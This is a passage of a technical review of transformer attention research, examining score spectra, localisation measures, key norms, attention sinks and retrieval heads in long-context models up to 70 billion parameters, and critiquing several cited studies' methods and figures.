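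The assumptions limit the theory's relevance here in other ways. Queries and keys share one weight matrix, the number of tokens stays fixed while the model's width grows, and the number of training examples grows with the square of the width. Most importantly, the token vectors are random and vary equally in all directions. Given enough such tokens, the scores would have the same spectrum as the weight product, so the theory can't produce the difference between the two spectra that is Lee's main finding.

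### Latent attention

Some recent models, such as DeepSeek-V3, use multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. This could change the spectra, so results from Llama models may not apply to these models.

In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics of Multi-head Latent Attention*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained three versions of a 130-million-parameter model on 256 tokens at a time. One used standard attention, one applied rotary encoding before the compression, and one, called decoupled, kept the rotary part separate and shared it across heads. They report 60 to 65 outliers per layer in the weights of the first two versions and none in the decoupled version. They conclude that sharing the rotary part prevents training from concentrating the weights in a few directions.

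The evidence for this is weak. The threshold for an outlier depends on the shape of the matrix. The paper's formula gives 4 for standard attention but about 20 for the decoupled version, so the same eigenvalue could count as an outlier in one and not in the other. Some of the results also conflict with the paper's description of its method. It reports 60 outliers and a stable rank of about 45 for the version with early rotary encoding, but the matrix it describes for that version has rank at most 32, so neither number is possible.

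Their analysis covers only weights and combines all the heads in a layer, so it can't be compared with Lee's results for single heads. The standard and decoupled versions had nearly the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error), 26.89 and 26.86, despite the reported differences in their spectra. Models with different weight spectra can apparently perform equally well, so a change in the weight spectrum at 70B wouldn't by itself mean that attention worked differently.

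### Attention weights as random matrices

In *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026) analyse the attention weights after softmax in an untrained head, whose parameters are random. They prove that the attention weights have one singular value close to 1, which corresponds to averaging over all tokens, and that almost all the others are much smaller, in proportion to 1/√L. These small singular values have the same distribution as those of a simpler matrix, made by adding the scores to independent random noise in fixed proportions. Earlier work treated the attention weights as independent and predicted a Marchenko–Pastur distribution. The true distribution extends further, because scores that share a query or a key are not independent.

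The result gives a precise null baseline, but not for a 70B model at long context. It assumes that all token vectors are perpendicular, which is possible only if the context is no longer than the model's width. A 70B model with a width of 8,192 would reach that limit at 8,192 tokens, a sixteenth of 128K. The proof also assumes that the head dimension grows with the width, but developers have kept it at 128, and it covers attention without a causal mask. Finally, it requires scores of moderate size. Hayase and colleagues expect the approximation to fail once the typical score grows to about the square root of log L, and trained heads that focus on a few tokens may well be past that point.

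Li and Yao address trained heads and long texts more directly. They prove that the stable rank of causal attention grows in proportion to log L, where L is the number of tokens, so it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 between 1,024 and 131,072 tokens. However, the proof applies to a simplified head, made by placing the singular values of the real scores in descending order along the diagonal of an otherwise empty table, then applying the mask and softmax. It also assumes that a fixed number of singular values are far above log L and that the rest stay below a constant.

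The simplification discards the patterns that show which tokens each component involves, and these patterns affect the result. Li and Yao compare two score tables with the same singular values. In the first, one cell has a large score and the rest are zero, and softmax without a mask gives attention weights with two singular values close to 1. In the second, every cell has that large score divided by L, so each token spreads its attention evenly and the attention weights have rank 1.

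In their measurements on GPT-2 at 1,024 tokens, the median stable rank was 1.18 for the real attention weights and 27.5 for the simplified ones. On a measure that gives more weight to small singular values, the order was reversed, with 314 for the real weights and 95 for the simplified ones. The overall distributions of singular values became more similar as the text grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, but that comparison counts every singular value equally, and most are close to zero in both cases.

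Attention sinks are a likely reason for the low stable rank. If every token puts 80% of its attention on the first token, all the rows are nearly the same, and one component dominates the table regardless of the other tokens' scores. The stable rank of a 70B model's attention weights may therefore depend mostly on how strong its sinks remain at 128K tokens, which would make it a poor measure of how many dimensions the scores use.

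## Whether score patterns spread over many positions or sit on a few

The singular values of the scores show how strong each component is, but not how many tokens it involves. In small models, the column patterns spread over a text about as evenly, on average, as random vectors do, though some sit almost entirely on one token. Lee's survey includes a proof that the patterns must spread out, but the proof contains an error, and the corrected version guarantees almost nothing even at 128K tokens. No published study seems to have measured how evenly the patterns spread in a 70B model.

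### Two measures of spread

A column pattern has one entry per token, and the squares of its entries add up to one. Each square is therefore the share of the pattern that sits on that token. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is the sum of the squared shares, or equivalently the sum of the fourth powers of the entries:

IPR = Σ v_j⁴.

Multiplying the IPR by the number of tokens, L, makes texts of different lengths comparable. These are some patterns over four tokens.

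| Pattern | Shares | IPR | IPR × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 25% on each token | 0.25 | 1 |
| (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) | 50% on two tokens | 0.5 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 100% on one token | 1 | 4 |

A pattern that spreads evenly over m of L tokens scores L/m, so the measure runs from 1 for an even spread over all tokens to L for a pattern on a single token. If the entries are random numbers from a normal distribution, the measure is about 3, because the average fourth power of such a number is three times the square of its variance.

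*Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) uses the inverse participation ratio (IPR) to distinguish spread-out vectors from localised ones, which keep most of their weight on a fixed number of positions as the vector gets longer. As a text grows from 256 to 131,072 tokens, IPR × L, where L is the number of tokens, stays near 3 for a random pattern but rises from 26 to about 13,100 for a pattern that stays on ten tokens. The two cases are therefore much easier to tell apart in a long text than in a short one.

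Key incoherence (μ_K) describes the keys rather than the score patterns. It is the largest squared key length in a text divided by the average squared key length. Four keys with squared lengths of 4 each give a μ_K of 1, and squared lengths of 6, 4, 3 and 3 give 1.5. If only one key has nonzero length, μ_K is 4, the highest possible value for four tokens.

### Lee's results and what random vectors would give

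In Lee's sixteen models, key incoherence is about 1.5, with no trend from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. It is at most 5 in 99.8% of the 5,888 key-value heads and exceeds 5 in about a dozen. The highest value, 26, comes from OPT 350M. In a text of 256 tokens, that value would mean that one key accounts for a tenth of the keys' total squared length. If heads above 5 were equally rare in Llama 3 70B, only one or two of its 640 key-value heads would exceed 5, and a median would not reveal them.

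The average IPR × L ranges from 2.85 to 3.63 across the models, with a mean of 3.17. Within each model, it varies by less than 2% across the five books.

Random vectors would give similar results for both measures. If a key has d_h independent Gaussian entries with variance 1, its squared length follows a chi-square distribution with mean d_h. The μ_K of a text is then roughly the largest of L draws from this distribution, divided by d_h. The table shows typical values.

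| Context length | Head dimension 64 | Head dimension 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.56 | 1.38 |
| 1,024 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| 32,768 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| 131,072 | 1.98 | 1.65 |

Lee states that μ_K tends to 1 for random keys. This would be true if the head dimension grew while the text stayed the same length, but developers have kept the head dimension at 128 while contexts have grown. A longer text has more chances to contain an unusually long key vector, so the baseline slowly rises. If μ_K in a 70B model increased from 1.4 at 256 tokens to 1.65 at 131,072, chance alone could explain the change.

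These baselines are only approximate for trained models. Trained keys vary more along some directions than others, which makes their lengths less even. For example, Gaussian keys with 20 equally strong directions would have a μ_K of about 2.1 at 256 tokens. A large component shared by all the keys would instead make their lengths more alike. A fairer comparison would use random keys with the same average and variance in each direction as the model's keys.

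An average IPR × L near 3 can include patterns that don't look random. A pattern shaped like a sine wave across the text scores 1.5. If half of a head's patterns scored 1.5 and the other half 4.5, the average would still be 3.

### Correcting the delocalisation lemma

Lee presents a lemma, or intermediate result, meant to explain why score patterns spread out whenever key incoherence is low. The corrected argument has four steps.

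1. Centring the scores has the same effect as subtracting the average key from every key. Let K be the table of centred keys, with one row per token. Every column pattern v then equals Kw for some vector w with d_h entries, so the entry for token j is the dot product of its centred key with w.
2. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Because v has length one, w can be no longer than 1/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of K. The share of v on token j is therefore at most the squared length of its key divided by σ_min².
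3. The largest squared key length is μ_K times the average, and the average is at most d_h σ_max² / L, where σ_max is the largest singular value of K. No token's share can therefore exceed μ_K d_h κ² / L. Here κ is the condition number, σ_max / σ_min, which is high if the keys vary much more in some directions than in others.
4. The IPR can't exceed the largest share, so

IPR × L ≤ μ_K × d_h × κ².

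Lee divides by L one extra time in the last step, and so concludes that IPR × L tends to zero as the text grows. This is impossible, because IPR × L is at least 1, the value it takes when a pattern is spread evenly over all positions.

The corrected bound is very loose and doesn't shrink with length. Lee's measured condition numbers range from about 20 to 570. With a μ_K of 1.5, they give the following limits on IPR × L.

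| Condition number | Head dimension 64 | Head dimension 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all directions equally strong) | 96 | 192 |
| 20 | 38,400 | 76,800 |
| 570 | 31 million | 62 million |

IPR × L can never exceed L, which is 1,024 for the longest texts in Lee's survey and 131,072 at 128K. At 1,024 tokens, the lemma's bound rules out nothing at any measured condition number. At 128K with a head dimension of 128, it rules out something only if the condition number is near the bottom of the measured range, and even a condition number of 20 would allow one token to hold 59% of a pattern. The condition number could also differ in a 70B model or on a longer text. The lemma therefore gives no reason to expect spread-out patterns at 70B, so whether they persist has to be measured.

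Even if the bound were tighter, a low μ_K alone would not show that the score patterns are spread over many positions. Suppose that 99 of 100 tokens have the key (1, 0) and the last has the key (0, 1). All the keys have the same length, so μ_K is exactly 1. But the last key is the only one in its direction, so after centring, the scores have only one column pattern, with 99% of its mass on the last token, and IPR × L is 98.

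Leverage scores account for direction without using the condition number. A token's leverage is the largest share of any pattern built from the keys that can fall on that token. In the example, the last token's leverage is 0.99. *Compactor* (2025) uses these scores to decide which keys to keep in a compressed cache, because a key with high leverage contains information that the others lack, even if few queries match it.

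The leverages in a text add up to at most d_h, which is 128 here, so their average at 131,072 tokens is at most 128/131,072, or about 0.1%. If the highest leverage in a head were ten times this, IPR × L could not exceed 1,280, which is 1% of its maximum. Leverage would then give a useful bound where the lemma does not, but calculating it requires measuring the keys for the specific model and text.

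### Patterns that sit almost entirely on one token

In the companion paper, Lee measured β, the largest share that a pattern has on any single token, multiplied by √L. At 256 tokens, √L is 16, so a β of 16 means that the whole pattern sits on one token. Across the five models, the median β was between 2.5 and 5.6, and the maximum was about 14. The table lists the share for each of these figures and the lowest IPR × L compatible with it.

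| Pattern at 256 tokens | β | Largest share on one token | IPR × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical random pattern | 0.56 | 3.5% | about 3 |
| Lowest median | 2.5 | 16% | at least 7 |
| Highest median | 5.6 | 35% | at least 32 |
| Maximum | 14 | 88% | at least 196 |
| Single spike | 16 | 100% | 256 |

The medians look inconsistent with the survey, where the average IPR × L is close to 3. If half of all patterns in a model had a β of 5.6 or more, the average would be at least 16. The medians therefore probably describe the most uneven pattern in each head. They are still well above chance, because the most uneven of 128 random patterns would typically have a β of only about 1.1. In a typical head, at least one pattern apparently has between a sixth and a third of its mass on one token, and in the most extreme head, one pattern has nearly all its mass on one token.

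Lee attributes the limited range of β to the delocalisation lemma, but the corrected lemma allows any β at this length. Lee also reports that β doesn't grow with model size or head dimension. This finding covers models of up to 7 billion parameters at a single context length, so it provides no evidence about longer texts, where β could differ widely. At 131,072 tokens, β would be about 0.06 for a random pattern and 317 for a pattern with 88% of its mass on one token.

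The maximum covers all components, including the weakest, so the nearly localised patterns may account for very little of the variance in the scores. They could still have a large effect on attention.

### How spread-out scores produce concentrated attention

Scores spread over a whole text can produce attention weights concentrated on one token. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) depends only on a pattern's shape, because the pattern is always scaled to length one, while softmax also depends on the size of the scores. For example, multiplying every score in a row of 1,024 Gaussian-distributed scores by six leaves the row's IPR unchanged but concentrates the attention on fewer tokens.

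| Standard deviation of the scores | IPR × L of the scores | Weight on the top token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 | 1.5% |
| 3 | about 3 | 25% |
| 6 | about 3 | 70% |

Hong and Lee, in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers*, identify attention's sensitivity to the variance of its scores as a main cause of unstable training. When the variance is high, attention can collapse onto a single token. They found that forms of attention that control the variance, or are insensitive to it, prevent this collapse.

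*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) applies the IPR to the attention weights of untrained models, so it measures a different quantity from Lee's. If the scores are small, attention spreads over the text and a layer outputs roughly the average of all tokens. If they exceed a critical scale, attention concentrates on a few tokens. This IPR can therefore be high in a head whose score patterns all look random. In a one-layer model trained on simple stories, starting from large weights drove the entropy of attention, a measure of how evenly it spreads, close to zero.

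An attention sink can take most of a head's attention while accounting for very little of the variance in its scores. Suppose a head's scores at 131,072 tokens are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, except that the first token always scores 15.2 above the average of the rest. The first token then gets 80% of the attention, but its higher score affects only one of 131,072 columns, so it accounts for about 0.04% of the variance. Every other component could be spread over the whole text, and a study that examined only the components holding 90% of the variance would miss the sink.

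After softmax, a head that sends most of its attention to the first token (an attention sink) would look highly localised. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) points out that if every token attends only to the first, the attention weights have a single component, whose column pattern is a spike on that token. The paper therefore weights each token by the attention it receives before computing the spectrum. On 200 inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the results of this method depended less on the strength of the sink than those of the usual spectrum did, and they tracked the variety in a head's output more closely. A head can have a strong sink and still move varied information between the other tokens.

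### A different meaning of "localised"

Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, explain which trained weights lead to localised attention in terms of the eigenvalues of a head's query-key weight product, adjusted for how the token vectors vary. A positive eigenvalue makes the head favour tokens that resemble the current one along some direction, and a negative eigenvalue makes it favour tokens that differ from it.

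Their analysis replaces softmax with straight-line segments and assumes that each token's vector is the previous one plus random noise. For each position, they calculate the probability that the token's signal reaches the training gradient, which determines how the model's weights change. They call attention localised if this probability is high at only some positions.

Attention localises on a few positions when the eigenvalues of a head's query-key weight product cluster around a value other than zero. It starts to localise once r, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the factor that scales the scores, is well above 2 or well below −2. For example, if a head of dimension 128 has 128 eigenvalues of 0.5, their sum is 64 and r is 64/√128, or about 5.7. If half of them are −0.5 instead, r is 0 and attention stays nearly uniform. If the weight products of these two heads are symmetric, as the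 theory assumes, they have the same singular values, so their effective rank can't show which head localises.

These results don't conflict with Lee's, because Bao and colleagues use "localised" for something much broader than a spike. In the limiting case they analyse, the contributing tokens occupy a fraction 1/r of the text, starting from the middle. In one of their examples r is 5.12, so about a fifth of the text contributes, which would be 25,600 tokens at 128K. A pattern spread evenly over those tokens would have an IPR × L of 5.12, which Lee would count as spread out.

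Bao and colleagues conclude that a larger embedding dimension, the length of each token's vector, makes localisation easier. This does not necessarily mean that attention is more localised in a 70B model, because they treat the weight product as a full square matrix. In Llama 3 70B, that product has at most 128 nonzero eigenvalues, even though the token vectors have 8,192 entries. The head dimension, which is 128 in both the 8B and 70B models, limits the effect.

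The main experiment used a one-layer, one-head model that read 64 tokens at a time. A penalty added during training pushed the eigenvalues towards the localising condition. Prediction improved, and attention entropy rose, which means that the weights became more even although the model was more localised by the paper's definition. On real text, the contributing tokens formed separate stripes instead of the single block that the theory predicts.

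### Key lengths in models of up to 70 billion parameters

Lee argues that a few very long keys would pull attention towards fixed targets, and proposes monitoring μ_K during training, with a warning at 5. But *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression* (2024) found that short keys often receive more attention than long ones, though the relationship is weak in some layers. The paper uses this finding to shrink the key-value cache by dropping the longest keys first.

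Sink keys are typically short, and they attract attention through their direction. *OScaR* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the keys of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In each model, a few tokens had exceptionally short keys, and these tokens were the attention sinks. *PrefixQuant* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the largest entry in each key of Llama 2 7B. In the most uneven layers, the highest of these values was about 1.5 times the median, and the lowest was less than a ninth of the median.

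Key incoherence hardly registers a short key. If 1,023 keys have length 1 and one has length 1/9, μ_K is 1.001.

Su and colleagues also found outlier tokens with exceptionally long vectors in some models that process images or audio as well as text. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2026) reports more generally that key lengths vary significantly. Nothing in the attention mechanism prevents a high μ_K, so a low μ_K in small language models doesn't guarantee a low one in other models.

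Measuring keys after subtracting their average would be more informative. *SageAttention* (2024) reports that in image and video models, each key is the sum of a large part shared by all tokens and a small part of its own. Su and colleagues describe a similar pattern in language models, where a few entries of the keys are consistently very large. The shared part cancels out in the softmax, as the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes, but it affects μ_K.

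The corrected lemma also requires μ_K and the condition number of the centred keys. A μ_K of 1.5 for the original keys doesn't show that the centred value is low, because centring can raise μ_K. Suppose every key except one has a shared component of length 3 and its own component of length 1 at right angles to it. The remaining key is a sink of length zero. The ordinary keys have a squared length of 10, so μ_K is about 1. After centring, their squared length is about 1 and the sink's is about 9, so μ_K rises to about 9.

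The closest evidence on centred keys in long texts comes from *ManifoldKV* (Datta, Neeraj and colleagues, 2026), a method that compresses the cache by keeping the keys farthest from the average key. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 95.7% on the long-context test RULER at 4K tokens and 82.3% at 32K, but only 35.2% at 64K. Datta and colleagues infer that in a long text with many topics, all keys become almost equally distant from the average. If so, the μ_K of the centred keys would approach 1.

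However, they infer this from the drop in accuracy and don't report the distances. Another method, which compares each key's direction with that of the same average, still scored 81.1% at 64K, so the average still carried some useful information. Dividing the text into windows of 4,096 tokens, each with its own average, raised their method's score to 84.3%. This shows that local averages are better for choosing tokens, but not that the distances had become equal. A key's distance from the average was also almost unrelated to the attention it received, with a correlation of −0.06, so even an accurate measure of centred keys would be of little use for predicting where a head attends.

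Chen and colleagues plot the largest entry in each key of Llama 3 70B but give no summary figures for the keys. They do report how many tokens their method adds at the start of a text to absorb extreme values, which occur at the same positions as the short keys.

| Model | Tokens added |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 |

The larger model needs more tokens in both families, which suggests it has more positions with unusually short keys. The differences are small, though, and Mistral 7B also needs four tokens.

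*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) also found a difference between small and large models. Some tokens other than the first become sinks partway through the network, but these sinks are absent or very weak in small base models. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the keys of these tokens have ordinary lengths until layer 22 and are shorter than average after that. A 70B model could therefore have several short-key sinks that small models lack, even if its μ_K stayed near 1.5.

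## Which heads reach far back in contexts of 32K to 128K tokens

In a long text, the fact that answers a question may be tens of thousands of tokens back. Retrieval heads attend to such a fact and copy it. They make up a few per cent of all heads in full-attention models of up to 34 billion parameters, and mostly the same heads do this as the text gets longer. In a 70B model, a few selected heads can find the relevant passage among about 100,000 tokens, but no published study seems to have counted how many of the model's heads can do this.

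### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "retrieval head" and a way to find these heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a short statement, called the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle could answer. A head counts as copying a token if its highest attention weight falls on that token in the needle and the model then writes the same token in its answer. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies.

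Suppose the needle is the four-token password "blue heron forty two", hidden in 50,000 tokens about gardening, and the model repeats it correctly. One head behaves as follows.

| Token the model writes | Where the head's highest weight falls | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| blue | "blue" in the needle | Yes |
| heron | "heron" in the needle | Yes |
| forty | The first token of the text | No |
| two | "two" in a sentence about pots | No |

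The head copies two of the four tokens, so its score on this text is 0.5.

The score depends on which token gets the most attention, not on how much it gets. A head that gives a needle token 2% of its attention passes if no other token gets more, while a head that gives it 30% fails if the first token gets 60%. The test can therefore miss heads that find the needle but also have a strong attention sink. This could matter at 70B, since nearly three quarters of the heads in Llama 3.1 70B have strong sinks on short texts.

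Wu and colleagues tested dense models with 6 to 34 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Yi, Qwen1.5 and Mistral families, as well as Mixtral 8×7B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. They ran about 600 tests on each model, using texts of 1K to 50K tokens. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything, and only 3% to 6% had an average score above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. In Llama 2 7B, twelve heads copied at least one needle token in every context.

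*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) repeated the count in four models and found that retrieval heads made up 4.1% of attention heads in Llama 2, 4.6% in Llama 3.1, 7.5% in Qwen and 8.5% in OLMo. Developers often slow the rotation in rotary position encoding to support longer contexts, but retrieval heads were no rarer in models with slower rotation. In models with grouped-query attention, retrieval heads were spread across the groups, so query heads that share keys can still have different roles.

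If the 3% to 6% range held in Llama 3 70B, about 150 to 310 of its 5,120 heads would be retrieval heads. This is an extrapolation, and the share can differ twofold between model families, as it does between Llama 2 and OLMo.

To test whether models rely on these heads, Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 strongest in each model, about 5% of the total. Scores on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100 in every model, while disabling heads chosen at random from any layer lowered scores much less. The models still wrote fluent sentences, but they left out parts of the needle or made up an answer. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token.

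Larger models may recover less well from such damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) disabled retrieval heads in six Pythia models so that the direct effect in each was to reduce the right answer's lead over a wrong one by the same amount. In the 410M model, components that normally suppress copied words then suppressed them less, which left only 27% of the loss, compared with nearly 90% in the 12B model. If the trend continued, a 70B model would depend heavily on its retrieval heads. But Pythia models read at most 2,048 tokens, so the study tests the effect of model size but not of long contexts.

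### The same heads at different lengths

Mostly the same heads seem to act as retrieval heads after a model is trained to handle longer texts. Wu and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B, which has a context length of 4K tokens, with a version that other researchers had trained further to handle 80K. Across heads, the retrieval scores of base models and the models trained from them had correlations above 0.8, including after fine-tuning for chat. Most heads score close to zero, so correlations this high mean that largely the same few heads score well in both versions.

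The correlation between model families was below 0.1, which the paper attributes to different training recipes. But head numbers are arbitrary, so two models could have equivalent retrieval heads and still show almost no correlation.

Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, tracked individual heads through a larger context extension, from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. They trained 0.6-billion-parameter models in three designs, with three runs each. In two designs, every retrieval head found before the extension was still one afterwards. In the third, an average of 8.0 out of 8.3 remained. The extension also produced new retrieval heads, most clearly in the design with a head dimension of 128, where the average number rose from 4 to 7.

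These studies test stability by changing the weights. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead kept the weights of Llama 3.1 8B fixed and gave the model longer text. For each token in the question, they summed a head's attention to the relevant passages, then averaged these sums to get the head's score. Unlike the copying score, this score doesn't require the model to repeat anything.

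The next test, based on long chat histories, used the best heads to rank passages. On texts of 128K tokens, heads chosen at 32K found 85.2% of the relevant passages, compared with 85.6% for heads chosen at 128K. In another test, the heads chosen at 32K scored 63.9, compared with 67.2 for those chosen at 128K. Most of the useful heads are therefore the same at both lengths, but a survey at 32K could miss a few that matter at 128K.

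Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, mapped how far back each head in Qwen2.5 7B attends on average, using texts of 4K to 100K tokens. The heads that attended nearby and those that attended far back stayed largely the same across these lengths. They judged this from the maps and reported no measure of agreement, so the result supports a stable ordering of heads but doesn't show exactly how stable it is.

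Retrieval heads can keep their role in longer contexts but give less attention to the relevant text. In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 8B follow a path through a list of connections, where each step requires finding one entry. As the list grew to 32K tokens, single-step accuracy fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the right entry among the top 5%, but they gave it much less attention. The top 5% also contains more entries in a longer list, so the right entry could drop in rank and still be counted.

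The weak attention was at least part of the problem. When Ye and colleagues used the retrieval heads to pick out relevant tokens and raised those tokens' scores in every head, performance improved by up to 25% on difficult tests at 128K. The model had apparently located useful text but given it too little weight.

### Far-sighted heads and the rank of their weights

In Qwen2.5 7B, the heads that attend furthest back tend to have query-key weight products with a low effective rank. Yang, Shang and colleagues calculate this rank by applying the formula for Xu's participation ratio to the singular values, each divided by their sum. The result is 1 if only one component is nonzero and 128 if 128 components are equally strong. Lee instead counts the components that hold 90% of the variance. Yang, Shang and colleagues' explanation is that a head with a few strong components can search the whole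 text for particular content, while a head without them mostly attends to the first and most recent tokens. Researchers call a head with that attention pattern a streaming head.

They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by hiding a passkey at four depths in a 32K-token text. They converted key-value heads a few at a time to streaming heads, which attend only to the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens. Accuracy collapsed quickly when they started with the heads of lowest effective rank, but hardly changed when they started with the highest. Converting heads in random order gave results in between.

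A broader test on 21 tasks kept full attention in half of the key-value heads in each layer.

| Heads with full attention | Artificial retrieval and counting | Summarising | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.4 | 26.1 | 48.7 |
| Half with the lowest effective rank | 65.0 | 25.9 | 47.6 |
| Random half | 31.8 | 20.3 | 30.9 |
| Half with the highest effective rank | 8.8 | 19.0 | 23.3 |

The choice of measure matters a great deal. Selecting heads by stable rank, which depends mainly on the largest singular value, gave an overall score of only 32.5, barely better than selecting them at random. The connection between low rank and long reach may also vary between model families. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* used a different measure, based on how useful a head's dimensions are. Retrieval heads scored lower than other heads in Qwen but higher in OLMo, and the two Llama models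 showed no significant difference.

*Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that retrieval heads need few dimensions to rank tokens. A trained projection reduced each head's queries and keys to 16 dimensions before rotary encoding and recovered over 90% of the tokens that mattered. The experiments used Qwen3 models of 30 billion parameters and training documents of 32K to 80K tokens, much closer to the scales in question than Lee's 1,024-token texts. The result measures the dimensions needed to find important tokens, not the effective rank of all the scores.

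### Do different texts activate different heads?

A fixed list of retrieval heads could mislead if the active heads change with the input. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, recorded which heads copied each token of a random string hidden in a long text. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads were active at each token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once.

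They compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 strongest. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.35. It fell to 0.12 when they extended the fixed list to 100 heads. They conclude that even a longer fixed list omits most of the active heads.

The active heads change from token to token, but on this test they almost always come from the same tenth of the model's heads. Sets of such different sizes can't score high on this overlap measure. If all 13 active heads were on the list of 20, the overlap would be only 13/20, or 0.65. An overlap of 0.35 means that about 8 or 9 of the 13 were on it. With 100 heads on the list, the highest possible average is 0.13, so a result of 0.12 means that the list contained nearly all the active heads.

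This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that head roles are stable enough to identify from a single long text. It also agrees with the original study, in which the strongest heads were always active and weaker ones responded only to certain words.

Lin and colleagues also found that disabling the heads active at each token did far more damage than disabling an equal number from the fixed list. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as they disabled up to 20 active heads per token. But the comparison favours the active heads, because they were chosen after seeing which heads were about to copy each token. Still, the result shows that rarely active heads can matter at particular moments, which is a reason not to judge a 70B model by its top few heads alone.

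### What researchers have measured at 70 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, having applied their question-based score to Llama 3.1 70B. They chose 32 heads using 70 simple questions, then used them to rank passages for harder questions that required combining several facts. The texts were 90K to 120K tokens long. The table shows the share of relevant passages that ranked near the top in the chat-history test, both with the chosen heads and with an earlier method that uses every head.

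| Model | Heads chosen | Share of all heads | Found by chosen heads | Found by all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 2.4% | 76.5% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 1.6% | 85.6% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 0.6% | 77.5% | 45.6% |

The chosen heads worked about as well at 70B as at 3B, but the average over all heads worked much worse at 70B. So in the 70B model, the information about where to look is concentrated in particular heads at close to full context length. The same 32 heads also worked on a test with whole books, where they identified 95.5% of the relevant chapters, compared with 88.3% for all heads.

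These results don't show how many retrieval heads a 70B model has, because the researchers fixed the number in advance. They compared the chosen heads with random ones only in 7B and 8B models, and they didn't disable the chosen heads in the 70B model to test whether it relies on them.

The book test also suggests that large and small models differ more in how well they use relevant text than in how well they find it. The 3B model's heads found 87.9% of the relevant chapters, and the 70B model's heads found 95.5%. When each model judged claims about the books using the chapters its own heads had found, the 3B model scored 24.0 and the 70B model scored 76.7.

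In *ProxyAttn*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) report that different heads in Llama 3.1 70B focus on largely the same tokens at 128K, which seems at first to contradict the concentration described above. They took the 1,024 tokens that one head attends to most and added up another head's attention to them. The overlap was high in every layer they examined except the first, and remained substantial after they removed the attention sink. The heads differed mainly in how sharply they focused.

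But they measured this overlap in Llama 3.1 8B on texts of 8K tokens, where 1,024 tokens are an eighth of the text. Two heads could share that eighth and still attend most to different sentences within it.

The paper reports only benchmark scores for the 70B model. Its method averages the queries and keys of all 64 heads in a layer into a single stand-in head, which ranks blocks of text for the whole layer. Each head then attends only to the top-ranked blocks, with the number of blocks set separately for each head. On the long-context test RULER, the model scored 62.2 with this method and 65.0 with full attention.

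The small loss shows that a shared ranking can be enough to discard unimportant blocks at 70B. Each head still computes its own attention within the remaining blocks, so the loss doesn't measure how much the heads overlap. The researchers also used the shortcut only while the model read the prompt, and restored full attention while it wrote the answer, which is when retrieval heads copy. All heads could therefore share a rough filter while a few do the precise search.

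Evidence from models between 8B and 70B is also limited. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) maps a related type of head, which takes part in retrieval across languages, in Qwen2.5 32B and the 42-billion-parameter Phi-3.5. Each map shows a model's 50 highest-scoring heads, whatever their scores, so it shows where the candidates are but not how many heads are specialised.

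### Copying is only one use of a long text

Needle tests measure word-for-word copying, but summarizing or reasoning may require drawing on many passages and using new wording. The heads that copy may therefore not be the ones used for these tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues found that only 8 of the top 32 copying heads were also in the top 32 by their own question-based score. Chance would give an overlap of about one head, so the two groups are related but mostly different.

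The question-based heads also mattered more for copying itself. Disabling the top 32 of them caused almost complete failure on the needle test, while disabling the top 32 copying heads did much less damage. One possible reason is that some heads locate the passage before others copy from it, and the copying score measures only the copying.

Reasoning seems to depend on retrieval heads when the model writes out its steps. Wu and colleagues disabled these heads in Mistral 7B, and its performance fell when it reasoned step by step but hardly changed when it answered directly. A written chain of reasoning must refer back to the question and to earlier steps.

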